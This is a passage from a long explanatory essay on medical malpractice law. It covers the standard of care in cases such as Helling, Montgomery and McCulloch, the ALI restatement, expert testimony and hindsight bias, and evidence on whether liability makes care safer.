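Three of the nine justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession prescribed. They thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, or liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Justice Utter, who wrote for them, thought this fair because the patient was innocent and the doctors could have prevented the blindness with a simple test. Peizer objects that strict liability would be hard to apply throughout medicine, where doctors often take a calculated risk to avoid something worse.

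It was also unclear what *Helling* required of other doctors. The decision might have set a rule that ophthalmologists must test everyone, or a broad standard that doctors must give any test that is simple, cheap and reliable. Peizer compares it to an earlier attempt by judges to write a precise rule of conduct. In 1927, Justice Holmes of the U.S. Supreme Court held that drivers must stop, look and listen before crossing a railroad, and get out of the car if necessary. Seven years later, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be futile or dangerous, and warned judges against imposing rules that aren't based on experience.

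In 1975, Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* with a law meant to restore the old standard. It requires patients to prove that the defendant failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer thought the law would largely calm doctors' fears, although he expected *Helling* to keep some influence.

### What patients must be told

Courts have been much more willing to overrule doctors on warning patients about risks than on treatment. An operation's chance of success is a medical question, but doctors have no special expertise in what the patient cares about, which partly determines whether the risks are worth taking.

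Canada's Supreme Court moved away from the professional test for warnings in 1980, and Australia's High Court did the same in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker was almost blind in her right eye and agreed to an operation on it. The surgeon did not tell her that there was about a one-in-14,000 chance of inflammation in her good eye. The inflammation occurred, and she lost nearly all of her sight. Some respectable surgeons would not have warned her either, but the court held that this did not decide whether the surgeon had been negligent. According to *The Bolam Test Lives On*, the court rejected the Bolam test in favor of what "a reasonable person in the patient's position" would expect.

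The risk in *Rogers* was almost as remote as the one in *Helling*, and both courts held the doctors liable. *Rogers*, the Australian case, is easier to defend because a warning takes a minute, and the court could understand without any knowledge of eye surgery why a woman with one good eye would want to hear about a danger to it.

English law took longer to change. Lord Scarman had favored a patient-centered test in *Sidaway* in 1985, and the Lords left the issue aside in *Bolitho*. The change came in a Scottish case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not usually mention this risk, because she thought most women told of it would ask for a cesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered brain damage.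 The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. This test, rather than the *Bolam* test, would now apply to John Bolam's own complaint that nobody had warned him about fractures.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable, and this was the issue in *McCulloch*. If the court decides, it has to judge treatments after all.

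Neil McCulloch first entered the hospital with chest pain in March 2012. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, thought his condition did not fit the usual picture of pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart. He went home but soon came back when the pain returned. By the time Labinjoh visited him on April 3, the pain had gone, and she neither prescribed ibuprofen nor mentioned it as an option. He died four days later. His family argued that if she had told him about the drug, he would have taken it and survived.

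The Supreme Court's approach divides the cardiologist's work into stages:

| Stage | In McCulloch's case | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | No clear diagnosis of pericarditis | The profession |
| Choosing the reasonable treatments | Ibuprofen ruled out, as he had no pain | The profession |
| Telling the patient about those treatments and their material risks | No duty to mention ibuprofen | The court |

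The family lost at the second stage. Responsible medical opinion supported Labinjoh's view that the drug was not a reasonable option for the patient, so she had no duty to discuss it.

The result would have been different if she had considered ibuprofen reasonable but preferred not to prescribe it. She would then have had to tell him about it, even if no other cardiologist in Scotland would have done so. The patient's right to information therefore depends on a judgment that the doctor makes first and may never explain to the patient.

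The court gave several reasons for leaving that judgment to the profession. If courts made it instead, doctors might have to describe treatments that they and many colleagues thought wrong for the patient, patients might receive more information than they could use, and doctors could not know in advance which alternatives a court would later call reasonable. The first reason is persuasive when the alternative is dangerous, but less so for ibuprofen, which people buy without a prescription and which some cardiologists would have given him. Leaving out an option also prevents a patient who has never heard of it from asking for a second opinion on it.

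### The American restatement

The latest attempt in the United States to settle how far courts should defer to doctors comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its restatements summarize judge-made law, and courts often rely on them, though they are not binding. The Institute's members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice in May 2024, according to its *Torts* (2024).

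Section 5 requires the level of care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" by comparable providers in comparable conditions. Under this wording, customary practice is evidence of what competent care is, but a jury may find that the custom falls short of it.

According to Peters, who advised the project and supports the new wording, the drafters chose not to define the standard as the care a reasonable physician would give, apparently because they feared that jurors would make up their own medical norms. Peters thinks the two tests are equivalent in practice, since the patient would need an expert witness either way, and UNLV describes section 5 as a "reasonable physician" test. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard. Peters expected defense lawyers to object that the restatement abandoned custom, but the strongest objections came from the patients' side, which thought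 custom still counted for too much. In a January 2024 compromise, the drafters dropped the presumption but kept comments describing prevailing practice as usually competent.

Section 5 makes the most difference when doctors fail to do what they themselves think they should. In Peters's example of diabetes care, only one in four patients got the recommended number of tests. The other three-quarters would have had no complaint under a strict customary standard, but section 5 would let an expert testify that doctors regard the tests as part of competent care, even if few doctors carry them out.

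The restatement offers patients much less protection when the whole profession is sincerely mistaken. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies considered them competent care, and the ophthalmologists in *Helling* thought it competent not to test patients under 40, so Barbara Helling would probably lose under section 5. The restatement therefore adopts only part of Hand's principle. A jury can hold doctors to a higher standard than the one they practice only if that higher standard comes from doctors.

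American juries can nevertheless choose between credible experts, a power English judges lack. Peters expects juries to decide the outcome whenever each side has an expert who relies on credible scientific evidence, although in some cases more than one school of thought will be acceptable. In *Maynard* and *Bolitho*, disagreement between respectable experts was enough for the defendants to win.

Many states had moved away from custom before the Institute did. By 2000, according to Peters, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. Wyoming's Supreme Court said in 1981 that negligence is not excused just because others "practice the same kind of negligence". An adviser to the project later collected model jury instructions from all 50 states and found that most now use a reasonably prudent physician standard or something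 similar. But Peters also cites decisions from Connecticut in 2012, Wisconsin in 2017 and Nebraska in 2018 that still define the standard by custom. He warns that an exact count is nearly impossible, because courts in the same state often use conflicting language.

The U.S. Supreme Court cited the new restatement on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a free speech case in which a counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to talk therapy. According to The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog, Justice Jackson quoted section 5 in her dissent to explain what a standard of care is. She argued that states have long regulated medical treatment by holding professionals to such a standard. Justice Gorsuch cited section 11 in the majority opinion, which covers agreements between patients and providers to depart from standard care. He used that section to distinguish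 malpractice law, which sometimes allows such agreements, from Colorado's ban, which did not. Neither opinion decided whether section 5 should govern malpractice claims, which are mostly a matter of state law.

State courts may be slow to adopt the restatement. Aaron and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, expect states to adopt its recommendations at different times and to different degrees. They caution doctors that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now, according to the abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). Hall, who helped write the restatement, explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that restatements mainly synthesize existing decisions, so they have "very limited ability" to improve the law. He adds that tort law, which includes negligence, adapts to existing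 practices and is poorly suited to leading reform.

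## How experts, guidelines and hindsight shape the verdict

Whichever test a court uses, its evidence of what competent doctors do comes mainly from experts whom the two sides choose and pay. Peters supports the American restatement partly because he trusts juries to choose sensibly between such experts. Whether that trust is justified depends on how much the experts know about their colleagues' practice, and on whether anyone who knows a patient was harmed can still judge the care fairly.

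### From injury to verdict

A patient usually needs a medical expert before the lawsuit starts. Many American states require a certificate of merit, a statement that an expert has reviewed the care and thinks it fell below the standard. A North Carolina rule, as reproduced by the UNC School of Government in the early 2000s, required the patient's complaint to state that a prospective expert witness had reviewed the care and was willing to testify against it. It made an exception for facts that speak for themselves, which would cover a sponge left inside a patient. Such rules stop some baseless claims early, but they also make the profession a gatekeeper, because a patient who can't find a doctor willing to criticize a colleague usually can't sue.

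Each side then names its experts. If a party doesn't do this properly, a North Carolina judge can exclude the expert's testimony or postpone the trial, according to the UNC School of Government. Experts normally set out their opinions before trial so the other side can prepare its challenge. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer may ask how much the expert earns from testifying, whether the expert still treats such patients, and how the expert knows what other doctors do. In England, experts owe their first duty to the court rather than to the side that pays them, but the parties still choose them.

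Few malpractice claims reach a verdict. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 closed American claims. Patients dropped or courts dismissed 65.9% of them, another 22.8% settled for an average of $297,709, and about one in nine ended some other way. Experts also influence settlements, because a lawyer valuing a claim has to guess which experts a judge or jury would believe.

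### What experts know about their colleagues

In *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases*, Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005) give several reasons to distrust expert testimony. Lawyers use only experts who support their case, and may interview several doctors before finding one. They then coach that expert. Experts also earn more per hour from testifying than from their usual work, so some may be willing to say what the client needs.

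Even honest experts seldom know how common a practice is, because for most kinds of patient nobody has published research on what doctors usually do. They have to guess, and people tend to assume that others think as they do. In an earlier survey that Graber and colleagues cite, 64% of the community doctors with unorthodox views about medical practice thought those views were mainstream.

In *Ascertaining Customary Care in Malpractice Cases*, Cramm, Hartz and Green (2002) propose finding out what care is customary by asking those who know. Lawyers rarely do this, so experts rely on what they themselves consider acceptable. Doctors may not see this as a problem. In a focus group of 13 doctors and 7 lawyers, reported in *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002), the doctors favored the customary standard, which their own experts are least able to describe, over a reasonable-physician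 standard.

Graber and colleagues surveyed doctors about the care at issue in a real lawsuit. A 35-year-old woman had entered the hospital with severe abdominal pain, which her doctor, an internist in a small community, attributed to gastroenteritis and constipation. She had a perforated ulcer, and she died. The researchers summarized her records up to a few hours before her death, left out the death and the autopsy, and sent the summary to 20 randomly chosen primary care doctors in Iowa. The plaintiff's lawyer paid for the survey, and each doctor received $50.

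All 18 who replied would have ordered a CT scan or called in a surgeon, and 16 of them rated the care as below standard. So did all 16 academic doctors who received the same summary. At the first hearing, the defense lawyers asked to negotiate a settlement, which is extremely rare so early in a claim. The patient's lawyer thought the survey had influenced them.

The ulcer case was unusually clear. In four others that doctors had reviewed for an earlier study, between 37% and 62% of respondents thought the care was reasonable. An American jury might treat that as close to a tie, but under the Bolam test it would almost certainly clear the doctor. Even the two dissenters in the ulcer case were 11% of the sample, a larger share than the 11 surgeons out of about 1,000 who were enough in *De Freitas*. An English judge would still have to consider their reasons. One would have referred the woman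 to a psychiatrist for pain management and given her a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, which might be a rare example of an opinion that fails the logical analysis *Bolitho* requires.

Surveys also don't help when the two sides disagree about what happened, or when the question is whether a surgeon's hand slipped. Lawyers may avoid surveys because they cannot control the answers. Graber and colleagues accept that a survey cannot yet replace an expert witness, though it can support or contradict an expert's testimony.

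### Written guidelines and the circle between judges and doctors

A clinical practice guideline is written recommendations for treating a condition, usually from a specialist society or a public body. It seems to solve the problem of experts who don't know what their colleagues do, and unlike an expert's opinion, it is written before the patient is hurt. In court, the patient's lawyer may present it to show that the doctor left out a recommended step, and a doctor who took every step may present it as a defense. An expert normally explains to the court what the guideline means and whether it applies to the patient.

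But a guideline does not settle the standard of care by itself. Graber and colleagues note that guidelines often conflict with one another, or are too general to apply to a specific patient. Nor do they reliably show what doctors do, since Peters cites research in which nearly half of doctors did not follow them. Under a strict customary standard, a doctor could ignore a good guideline as long as most colleagues ignored it too. Under the Bolam test, the question is whether responsible doctors would accept the departure. The American restatement gives guidelines a clearer role, because it lists the state of medical knowledge among the circumstances that may matter, as *Regarded as Competent* points out.

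In practice, guidelines may carry more weight than this suggests. In *The Dangers Of Deferring To Doctors*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Foster writes that departing from an authoritative, evidence-based guideline "demands strenuous justification". He thinks evidence-based medicine is doing more than anything else to sideline the Bolam test.

Foster worries mainly about where guidelines come from. He sees a "dizzying circularity" in medical law, where judges rely on the judgment of doctors and doctors do what they think judges expect. His example is *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), in which the UK Supreme Court decided that doctors do not always need a court order before they withdraw artificial nutrition and hydration from a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness. Lady Black gave significant weight to guidance from medical bodies, above all the General Medical Council, which regulates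 British doctors.

Foster objects that much of that guidance merely restates what the medical bodies think the law requires. For example, the General Medical Council's 2010 guide told doctors caring for patients in a vegetative state that the courts required them to ask for a ruling. In December 2017, interim guidance accepted that some cases would not need one. The judges then looked to the profession's guidance when deciding what the law required. Each side could assume the other had done the hard thinking about what was best for the patient.

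Foster had represented a party that opposed the result in *Y*, so he is not a neutral observer. He also accepts the Bolam test for negligence, and objects only to extending the same deference to decisions about a patient's best interests, which are not purely medical. But negligence law can also be circular. If doctors start ordering a medical test because they fear being sued without it, the test becomes common, and an expert can then truthfully testify that competent doctors order it, even if nobody has shown that it helps patients.

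### How a known outcome changes the judgment

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first described hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once it is known to have happened. He gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Experts show this bias too. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a 1988 study in which doctors and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for real cases. Of those who did not know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but tried to answer as if they did not.

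Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of decisions and all the relevant information the decision maker had. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a heart bypass, and readers knew that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Those who read that the patient survived rated the decision more highly than those who read that the patient died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so readers learned nothing from the outcome about whether the surgeon had chosen well.

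Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, ran the experiment closest to what expert witnesses do. They took 21 real cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They divided the versions at random among 112 practicing anesthesiologists, the kind of specialists who testify in court, who judged whether the care was appropriate. For the same care, the share of favorable ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

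Other evidence suggests that the outcome need not dominate doctors' ratings. Graber and colleagues report that in their earlier survey, the defendant's handling of the case affected ratings much more than what happened to the patient. According to *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, most doctors in that research approved of the care in a case where the patient died, while 80% disapproved in a case of missed appendicitis where the patient lived. These results may differ from those of Caplan and colleagues because the latter chose cases in which the care was open to dispute. The outcome can more easily sway raters when the care is debatable, as it tends to be in contested malpractice claims.

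For the law, the most direct test is a mock trial in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or loose boats got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By the Hand formula, the city should hire an operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

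One group of students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. A second group heard the same actors give in substance the same testimony at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the 25 students at the meeting, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 15 of the 26 at the trial (58%) found the city negligent for not having done so.

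Most of the jurors who judged the city afterwards would thus have held it liable for doing what three-quarters of people thought right beforehand. The size of the gap is uncertain. The students decided without deliberating, and the judge did not tell them that the bakery had to prove its case, an instruction that might have made them more lenient. The experiment also cannot show which group judged the risk more accurately, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. A retired dock inspector testified that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, or slightly more than once a decade, and only some of those would have caused a flood. The current inspector had seen none in ten years. Reasonable people could put the risk above or below 10%. But even if the jurors' estimates were more accurate, courts are supposed to judge defendants by what they could have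 known at the time.

A bad outcome can also be evidence that a decision was bad. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when the outcome helps to show how good a decision was. Suppose, as an invented example, that one doctor in ten does a procedure carelessly, and that careless doctors injure one patient in 100 while careful ones injure one in 1,000. Once a patient is injured, the chance that the doctor was careless rises from 10% to about 53%, so a juror who becomes more suspicious on learning of the injury is reasoning correctly. This justifies using the outcome when nobody knows exactly what the doctor did, but not the harsher ratings in the bypass experiment, where readers already had all the relevant facts.

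### Whether peer practice keeps hindsight out

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who co-authored the flood experiment, has proposed that courts counter hindsight bias by measuring defendants against a norm that existed before the accident, such as an industry's customary practice. Jurors would then only have to check whether the defendant had followed the custom, instead of imagining what seemed reasonable at the time. Peters notes that Mississippi's Supreme Court gave this as a reason for deferring to medical custom in a 1985 case. Rachlinski admits that some customs are bad, but thinks courts lose a chance to avoid biased verdicts when they refuse to rely on good ones.

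The argument works if someone recorded the custom before the accident. In most malpractice cases nobody did, so an expert who knows about the injury has to say what was acceptable. The anesthesiologists in the experiment by Caplan and colleagues gave that kind of opinion. Without such a record, a peer standard can shift the influence of hindsight from the jury to the expert witnesses, where it is harder to detect.

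The Bolam test protects doctors from hindsight in a different way. Suppose ten experts would all have approved of a doctor's decision beforehand, but learning of the patient's death turns three of them against it. A judge who was free to choose between experts might side with one of the three. Under the Bolam test, the defense can call one of the other seven and will probably win. Hindsight still biases the experts, but it is less likely to decide the case. However, the test gives the same protection to a doctor whose care was poor from the start.

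Researchers have also tried to remove the bias directly, but most early attempts failed. Peters reports little benefit from warning people about hindsight, urging them to try harder, or paying them modest sums for accurate answers. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge told a third group of students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of these 25 students, 14 (56%) still held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning.

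Making people work through the alternatives has been more effective. In a 1988 study, neuropsychologists had to list a piece of evidence for each of three possible diagnoses, which reduced the bias to a statistically insignificant level. In another study, people judging the work of auditors whose client had gone bankrupt showed about two-thirds less bias when they had to estimate the chances of better outcomes and think of one themselves.

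A lawyer's appeal to fairness may work too. In a 1998 experiment, 29% of mock jurors who did not know the outcome thought the defendants negligent, compared with 57% of those who did. When the defense lawyer urged jurors not to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" or second-guess the defendants, the share among those who knew the outcome fell to 37%. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) reported promising results from an instruction to jurors. These results are hard to reconcile with the failure in the flood experiment, where the defense lawyer also asked jurors to imagine that no flood had happened. It is not yet clear which wording would work in a real courtroom.

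Courts could instead hold the trial in two parts, so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear how badly the patient was hurt. In a 1990 experiment with mock trials, defendants won more often this way, but the plaintiffs who won received more money. Jurors would still know from the trial itself that something had gone wrong. Hiding the outcome from experts is easier, and Graber and colleagues did so by ending their summary a few hours before the patient's death.

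Peters advises against reforms that help only defendants. Real trials differ from experiments, and they also contain biases that favor doctors, such as jurors' suspicion of people who sue. Removing only the bias that favors patients could make verdicts less accurate overall.

### How often claims end correctly

Critics have called malpractice litigation a lottery. President George W. Bush, quoted in a Cato Institute article, complained that doctors pay tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars to settle claims because they fear a massive jury award. The best-known test of this complaint is *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006). Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and decided whether the patient was injured and whether a medical error had probably caused the injury. The researchers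 then compared those judgments with what the insurers paid.

| Reviewers' judgment | Claims | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 653 (73%) | 236 (27%) |
| Injury without error | 515 | 145 (28%) | 370 (72%) |
| No injury | 37 | 6 (16%) | 31 (84%) |

About three-quarters of the claims ended as the reviewers thought they should. There were 151 wrongful payments (10% of all claims) and 236 wrongful refusals (16%). Studdert and colleagues conclude that the system more often denies money to patients who deserve it than gives money to those who don't. That is true of the totals, mainly because most of the claims had merit. But a claim without merit was about as likely to be paid (27%) as one with merit was to be refused (27%).

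Doctors have some grounds for complaint, because almost one payment in five went to a patient who had not been injured by an error. But more than a third of the patients who received nothing had been injured by one. Insurers also paid less for injuries without error, an average of $313,205 compared with $521,560 when there was an error. Payment was not random, since its likelihood rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% where reviewers saw little or no sign of error to 84% where they were virtually certain of one.

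Achieving this accuracy was slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and for every dollar patients received in compensation, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs.

The reviewers' judgments are an imperfect measure of the truth. Pairs of reviewers who read the same file agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error, and they agreed least about missed or delayed diagnoses. They were looking for medical error, which is close to negligence but not identical. They could also see from the files whether the insurer had paid, which may have biased their judgments toward the actual result and made the system look more accurate than it was. They also knew that the patient had been hurt. If that knowledge affected them as it did the anesthesiologists, they saw some errors that were not there, so the table overstates wrongful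 refusals and understates wrongful payments.

Only 15% of the claims went to a verdict. The balance between the two mistakes was very different at trial, with 52 wrongful refusals and 11 wrongful payments. Patients won 11 of the 117 verdicts in which reviewers found no error (9%) and only 39 of the 91 in which they found one (43%).

Peters finds the same pattern in *Doctors & Juries*, his review of three decades of research. Patients win about half of the jury trials in which independent medical reviewers think the evidence of negligence is strong. According to figures from his review in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, they win 20% to 30% of the unclear cases and 10% to 20% of the weak ones. In his 2024 article, Peters adds that medical reviewers disagree with one another 25% to 30% of the time, which is more often than juries disagree with them in weak cases.

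One of the studies, from New Jersey, used ratings by doctors who reviewed claims for a liability insurer. Patients won 42% of the cases these doctors called indefensible, 30% of the unclear ones and 21% of the defensible ones, according to Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*. An insurer's view of which claims it can defend is not an independent view of the care, but the results follow the same pattern, in which better evidence helps patients but doctors still usually win.

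Insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the claims that reach trial are not a random sample. The strong claims that reach a jury may have some weakness that a medical reviewer would miss, such as an unconvincing witness. Peters accepts that selection could explain some of the results, but he points out that malpractice patients win about half as often before juries as before judges, which is not true of most other injury cases. He suspects that doctors have better lawyers and experts, that the public distrusts patients who sue, and that jurors who can't choose between two experts find for the defendant.

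The law requires that last habit when the evidence is evenly balanced. It does not explain why patients lose half of the cases with strong evidence of negligence, since they only have to show that negligence is more likely than not.

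## Whether malpractice law makes care safer

Accurate verdicts compensate the right patients, but they make care safer only if doctors practice differently as a result. In theory, higher insurance premiums bring about this change. When a careless doctor injures a patient and the patient files a claim, the doctor's insurer pays the settlement or verdict. The insurer then charges the doctor or hospital more, which gives them a reason to take more care. If those who caused harm always paid for all of it, they would take every precaution that passes the Hand formula without being told which ones, because each would cost them less than the injuries it prevented.

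Researchers have measured each step of this loop, mostly in the United States.

### From injury to insurance bill

The loop is weakest at its first step, because most patients injured by negligence never file a claim. The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose reviewers read the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. They found that medical care had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays and attributed just over a quarter of these injuries to negligence.

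Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.2%. Statewide, they counted 3,570 claims and estimated 27,179 negligent injuries. That ratio, about one to eight, overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in the sample did not involve a negligent injury. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, reports that the reviewers found no medical injury behind 26 of the 51 claims.

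So most negligent doctors faced no claim, and most doctors who faced one had not been negligent in the reviewers' opinion. The second finding is less secure. Reviewers in Studdert's later study found merit in most claims, perhaps because they had the insurers' files as well as hospital records. The first finding rests on eight patients but is hard to dismiss, because even at the highest claim rate within the margin of error, about 97 in 100 negligently injured patients did not claim.

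As a rough calculation, suppose that 1.53% of negligently injured patients file claims, that insurers pay 73% of these claims, as in Studdert's study, and that each payment covers the whole loss. A precaution that prevents $100 of expected harm to patients then saves the doctor and insurer about $1.10 in total. A doctor who cared only about money would skip nearly every precaution the Hand formula requires.

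The threat of a claim has probably weakened since then. The number of paid claims against American doctors fell by 75% in 20 years, according to an article by Studdert and Hall quoted in Guts and Growth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). Possible reasons include laws that restrict claims and greater openness about medical errors, so the fall does not show that patients have been treated unfairly. Being sued is still common, and *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites survey data in which 31% of doctors had been sued for malpractice during their careers.

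Malpractice payments affect doctors mainly through the price of insurance. Many states cap noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and other losses that have no market price. Mizushima, Whaley and Yu (2025) found in *The Repeal of Noneconomic Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Insurance Premiums* that premiums rose when states lost their caps, and rose more for obstetricians and general surgeons than for internists. In Georgia, whose supreme court struck down a $350,000 cap in 2010, the increase for obstetricians was 23%, or $14,132, according to the American Medical Association, which campaigns for caps.

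That increase gave individual obstetricians no reason to be more careful, because they all had to pay it, careful or not. For the loop to work, insurers must charge careless doctors more. A paper from the Cato Institute reports that insurers charge high-risk doctors more than their peers and offer other incentives to reduce injuries. Supporters of caps reply that insurers do not turn the threat of liability into rewards for good care. Doctors who are sued also face burdens that insurance does not remove, including stress, lost time and damage to their reputation, even if they did nothing wrong.

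### How doctors respond

The clearest sign that doctors respond to malpractice law comes from states that replaced the locality rule with a national standard of care. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) compared how often doctors used various treatments and tests before and after the change. The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes 2015) found that county surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties.

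This is a large effect for a change in legal wording, and it supports the idea that professionals adjust to the standard by which courts will judge them. It is also somewhat surprising, because doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law in their own states and rely on rumors and anecdotes, as Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*. Perhaps hospitals, insurers and lawyers learn the law and pass it on. Moving toward the average may not improve care, however. Surgeons in a state that operated more than most would converge by operating less, even if the extra operations had helped their patients.

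In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital discharge records to examine quality directly. They found evidence that care may improve when the law begins to require a higher clinical standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary, the improvement appeared in areas where care had been worse, with no detectable effect elsewhere. Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality after states capped damages. The clinical standard set by law may therefore affect quality more than the amount doctors must pay in damages.

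Doctors can also respond to malpractice law by practicing defensive medicine, which means giving or withholding care mainly to avoid being sued. For example, they may order an unnecessary scan or refuse to perform a risky operation. Defensive medicine is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue, so researchers have few patients who can't to compare them with.

Active-duty U.S. military personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice, although their families can, and so can any patient whom the military sends to a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used records of nearly 12 million beneficiaries from 2003 to 2013. Because base and civilian hospitals differ, they compared the difference between treatment on and off base for active-duty patients with the same difference for family members and retirees, who can sue in both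 places. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which gave some active-duty patients the right to sue by moving them to civilian hospitals.

Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, reports that these patients received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no worse outcomes in measures such as deaths and hospital readmissions.

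This suggests that some of the care given under threat of a lawsuit is wasted. But military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may earn nothing from an extra test. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people, and few young, fit patients die in the hospital under any rules, so a moderate increase in deaths would be hard to detect. The published paper calls its evidence "suggestive".

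The threat of a lawsuit can also reduce treatment. In later research on childbirth in the military system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors who were immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more cesareans, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*. An operation can injure someone and lead to a lawsuit, which ordering a scan rarely does.

### Whether patients end up safer

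The final step is for changes in practice to reduce injuries. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared patients' outcomes under higher and lower liability risk. Some studies examined several outcomes, so the rows below add up to more than 37.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some evidence of an association |
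|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The studies they reviewed were too different to combine into one estimate.

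The most important evidence on the other side comes from five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, lists them as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Black and Zabinski (2015) compared changes in hospital safety in these states with changes in states whose law stayed the same. They measured safety using standard indicators of preventable harm from hospital records, and found that it gradually declined after the caps.

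*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a later version of the study that covered 31 states and 22 indicators. Adverse events rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. Needleman considers this the study most likely to detect deterrence, if it exists, because it is large, follows the same states before and after the caps, and pools many rare events.

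The study has weaknesses too. Only five states changed their law, all at around the same time, so other changes in those states could explain part of the result. The study also counts adverse events, many of which happen without any negligence. The published version is narrower than the working paper. Zabinski and Black report an increase in certain non-fatal events, and Courtemanche and Garuccio list the study among those that found no effect on deaths.

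Courtemanche and Garuccio's own review, from January 2026, covers more than 100 results on laws that limit malpractice claims. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce the use of services, except diagnostics and obstetrics, without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, which has an interest in the question, funded the work. The review's conclusion about safety also seems stronger than the evidence. Of the seven studies it counts as causal on caps and care outside obstetrics, two found better outcomes, three found no effect, and two, including Zabinski and Black's, found worse outcomes.

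One limit on claims, the reform of joint and several liability, does appear to improve safety. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of the negligent defendants, even one who was only slightly to blame. Some states now limit what such a defendant must pay. After these reforms, six results on childbirth showed improvement, three showed no effect, and none showed harm. A plausible reason is that doctors who can no longer rely on the hospital to pay the award have more to lose from their own mistakes.

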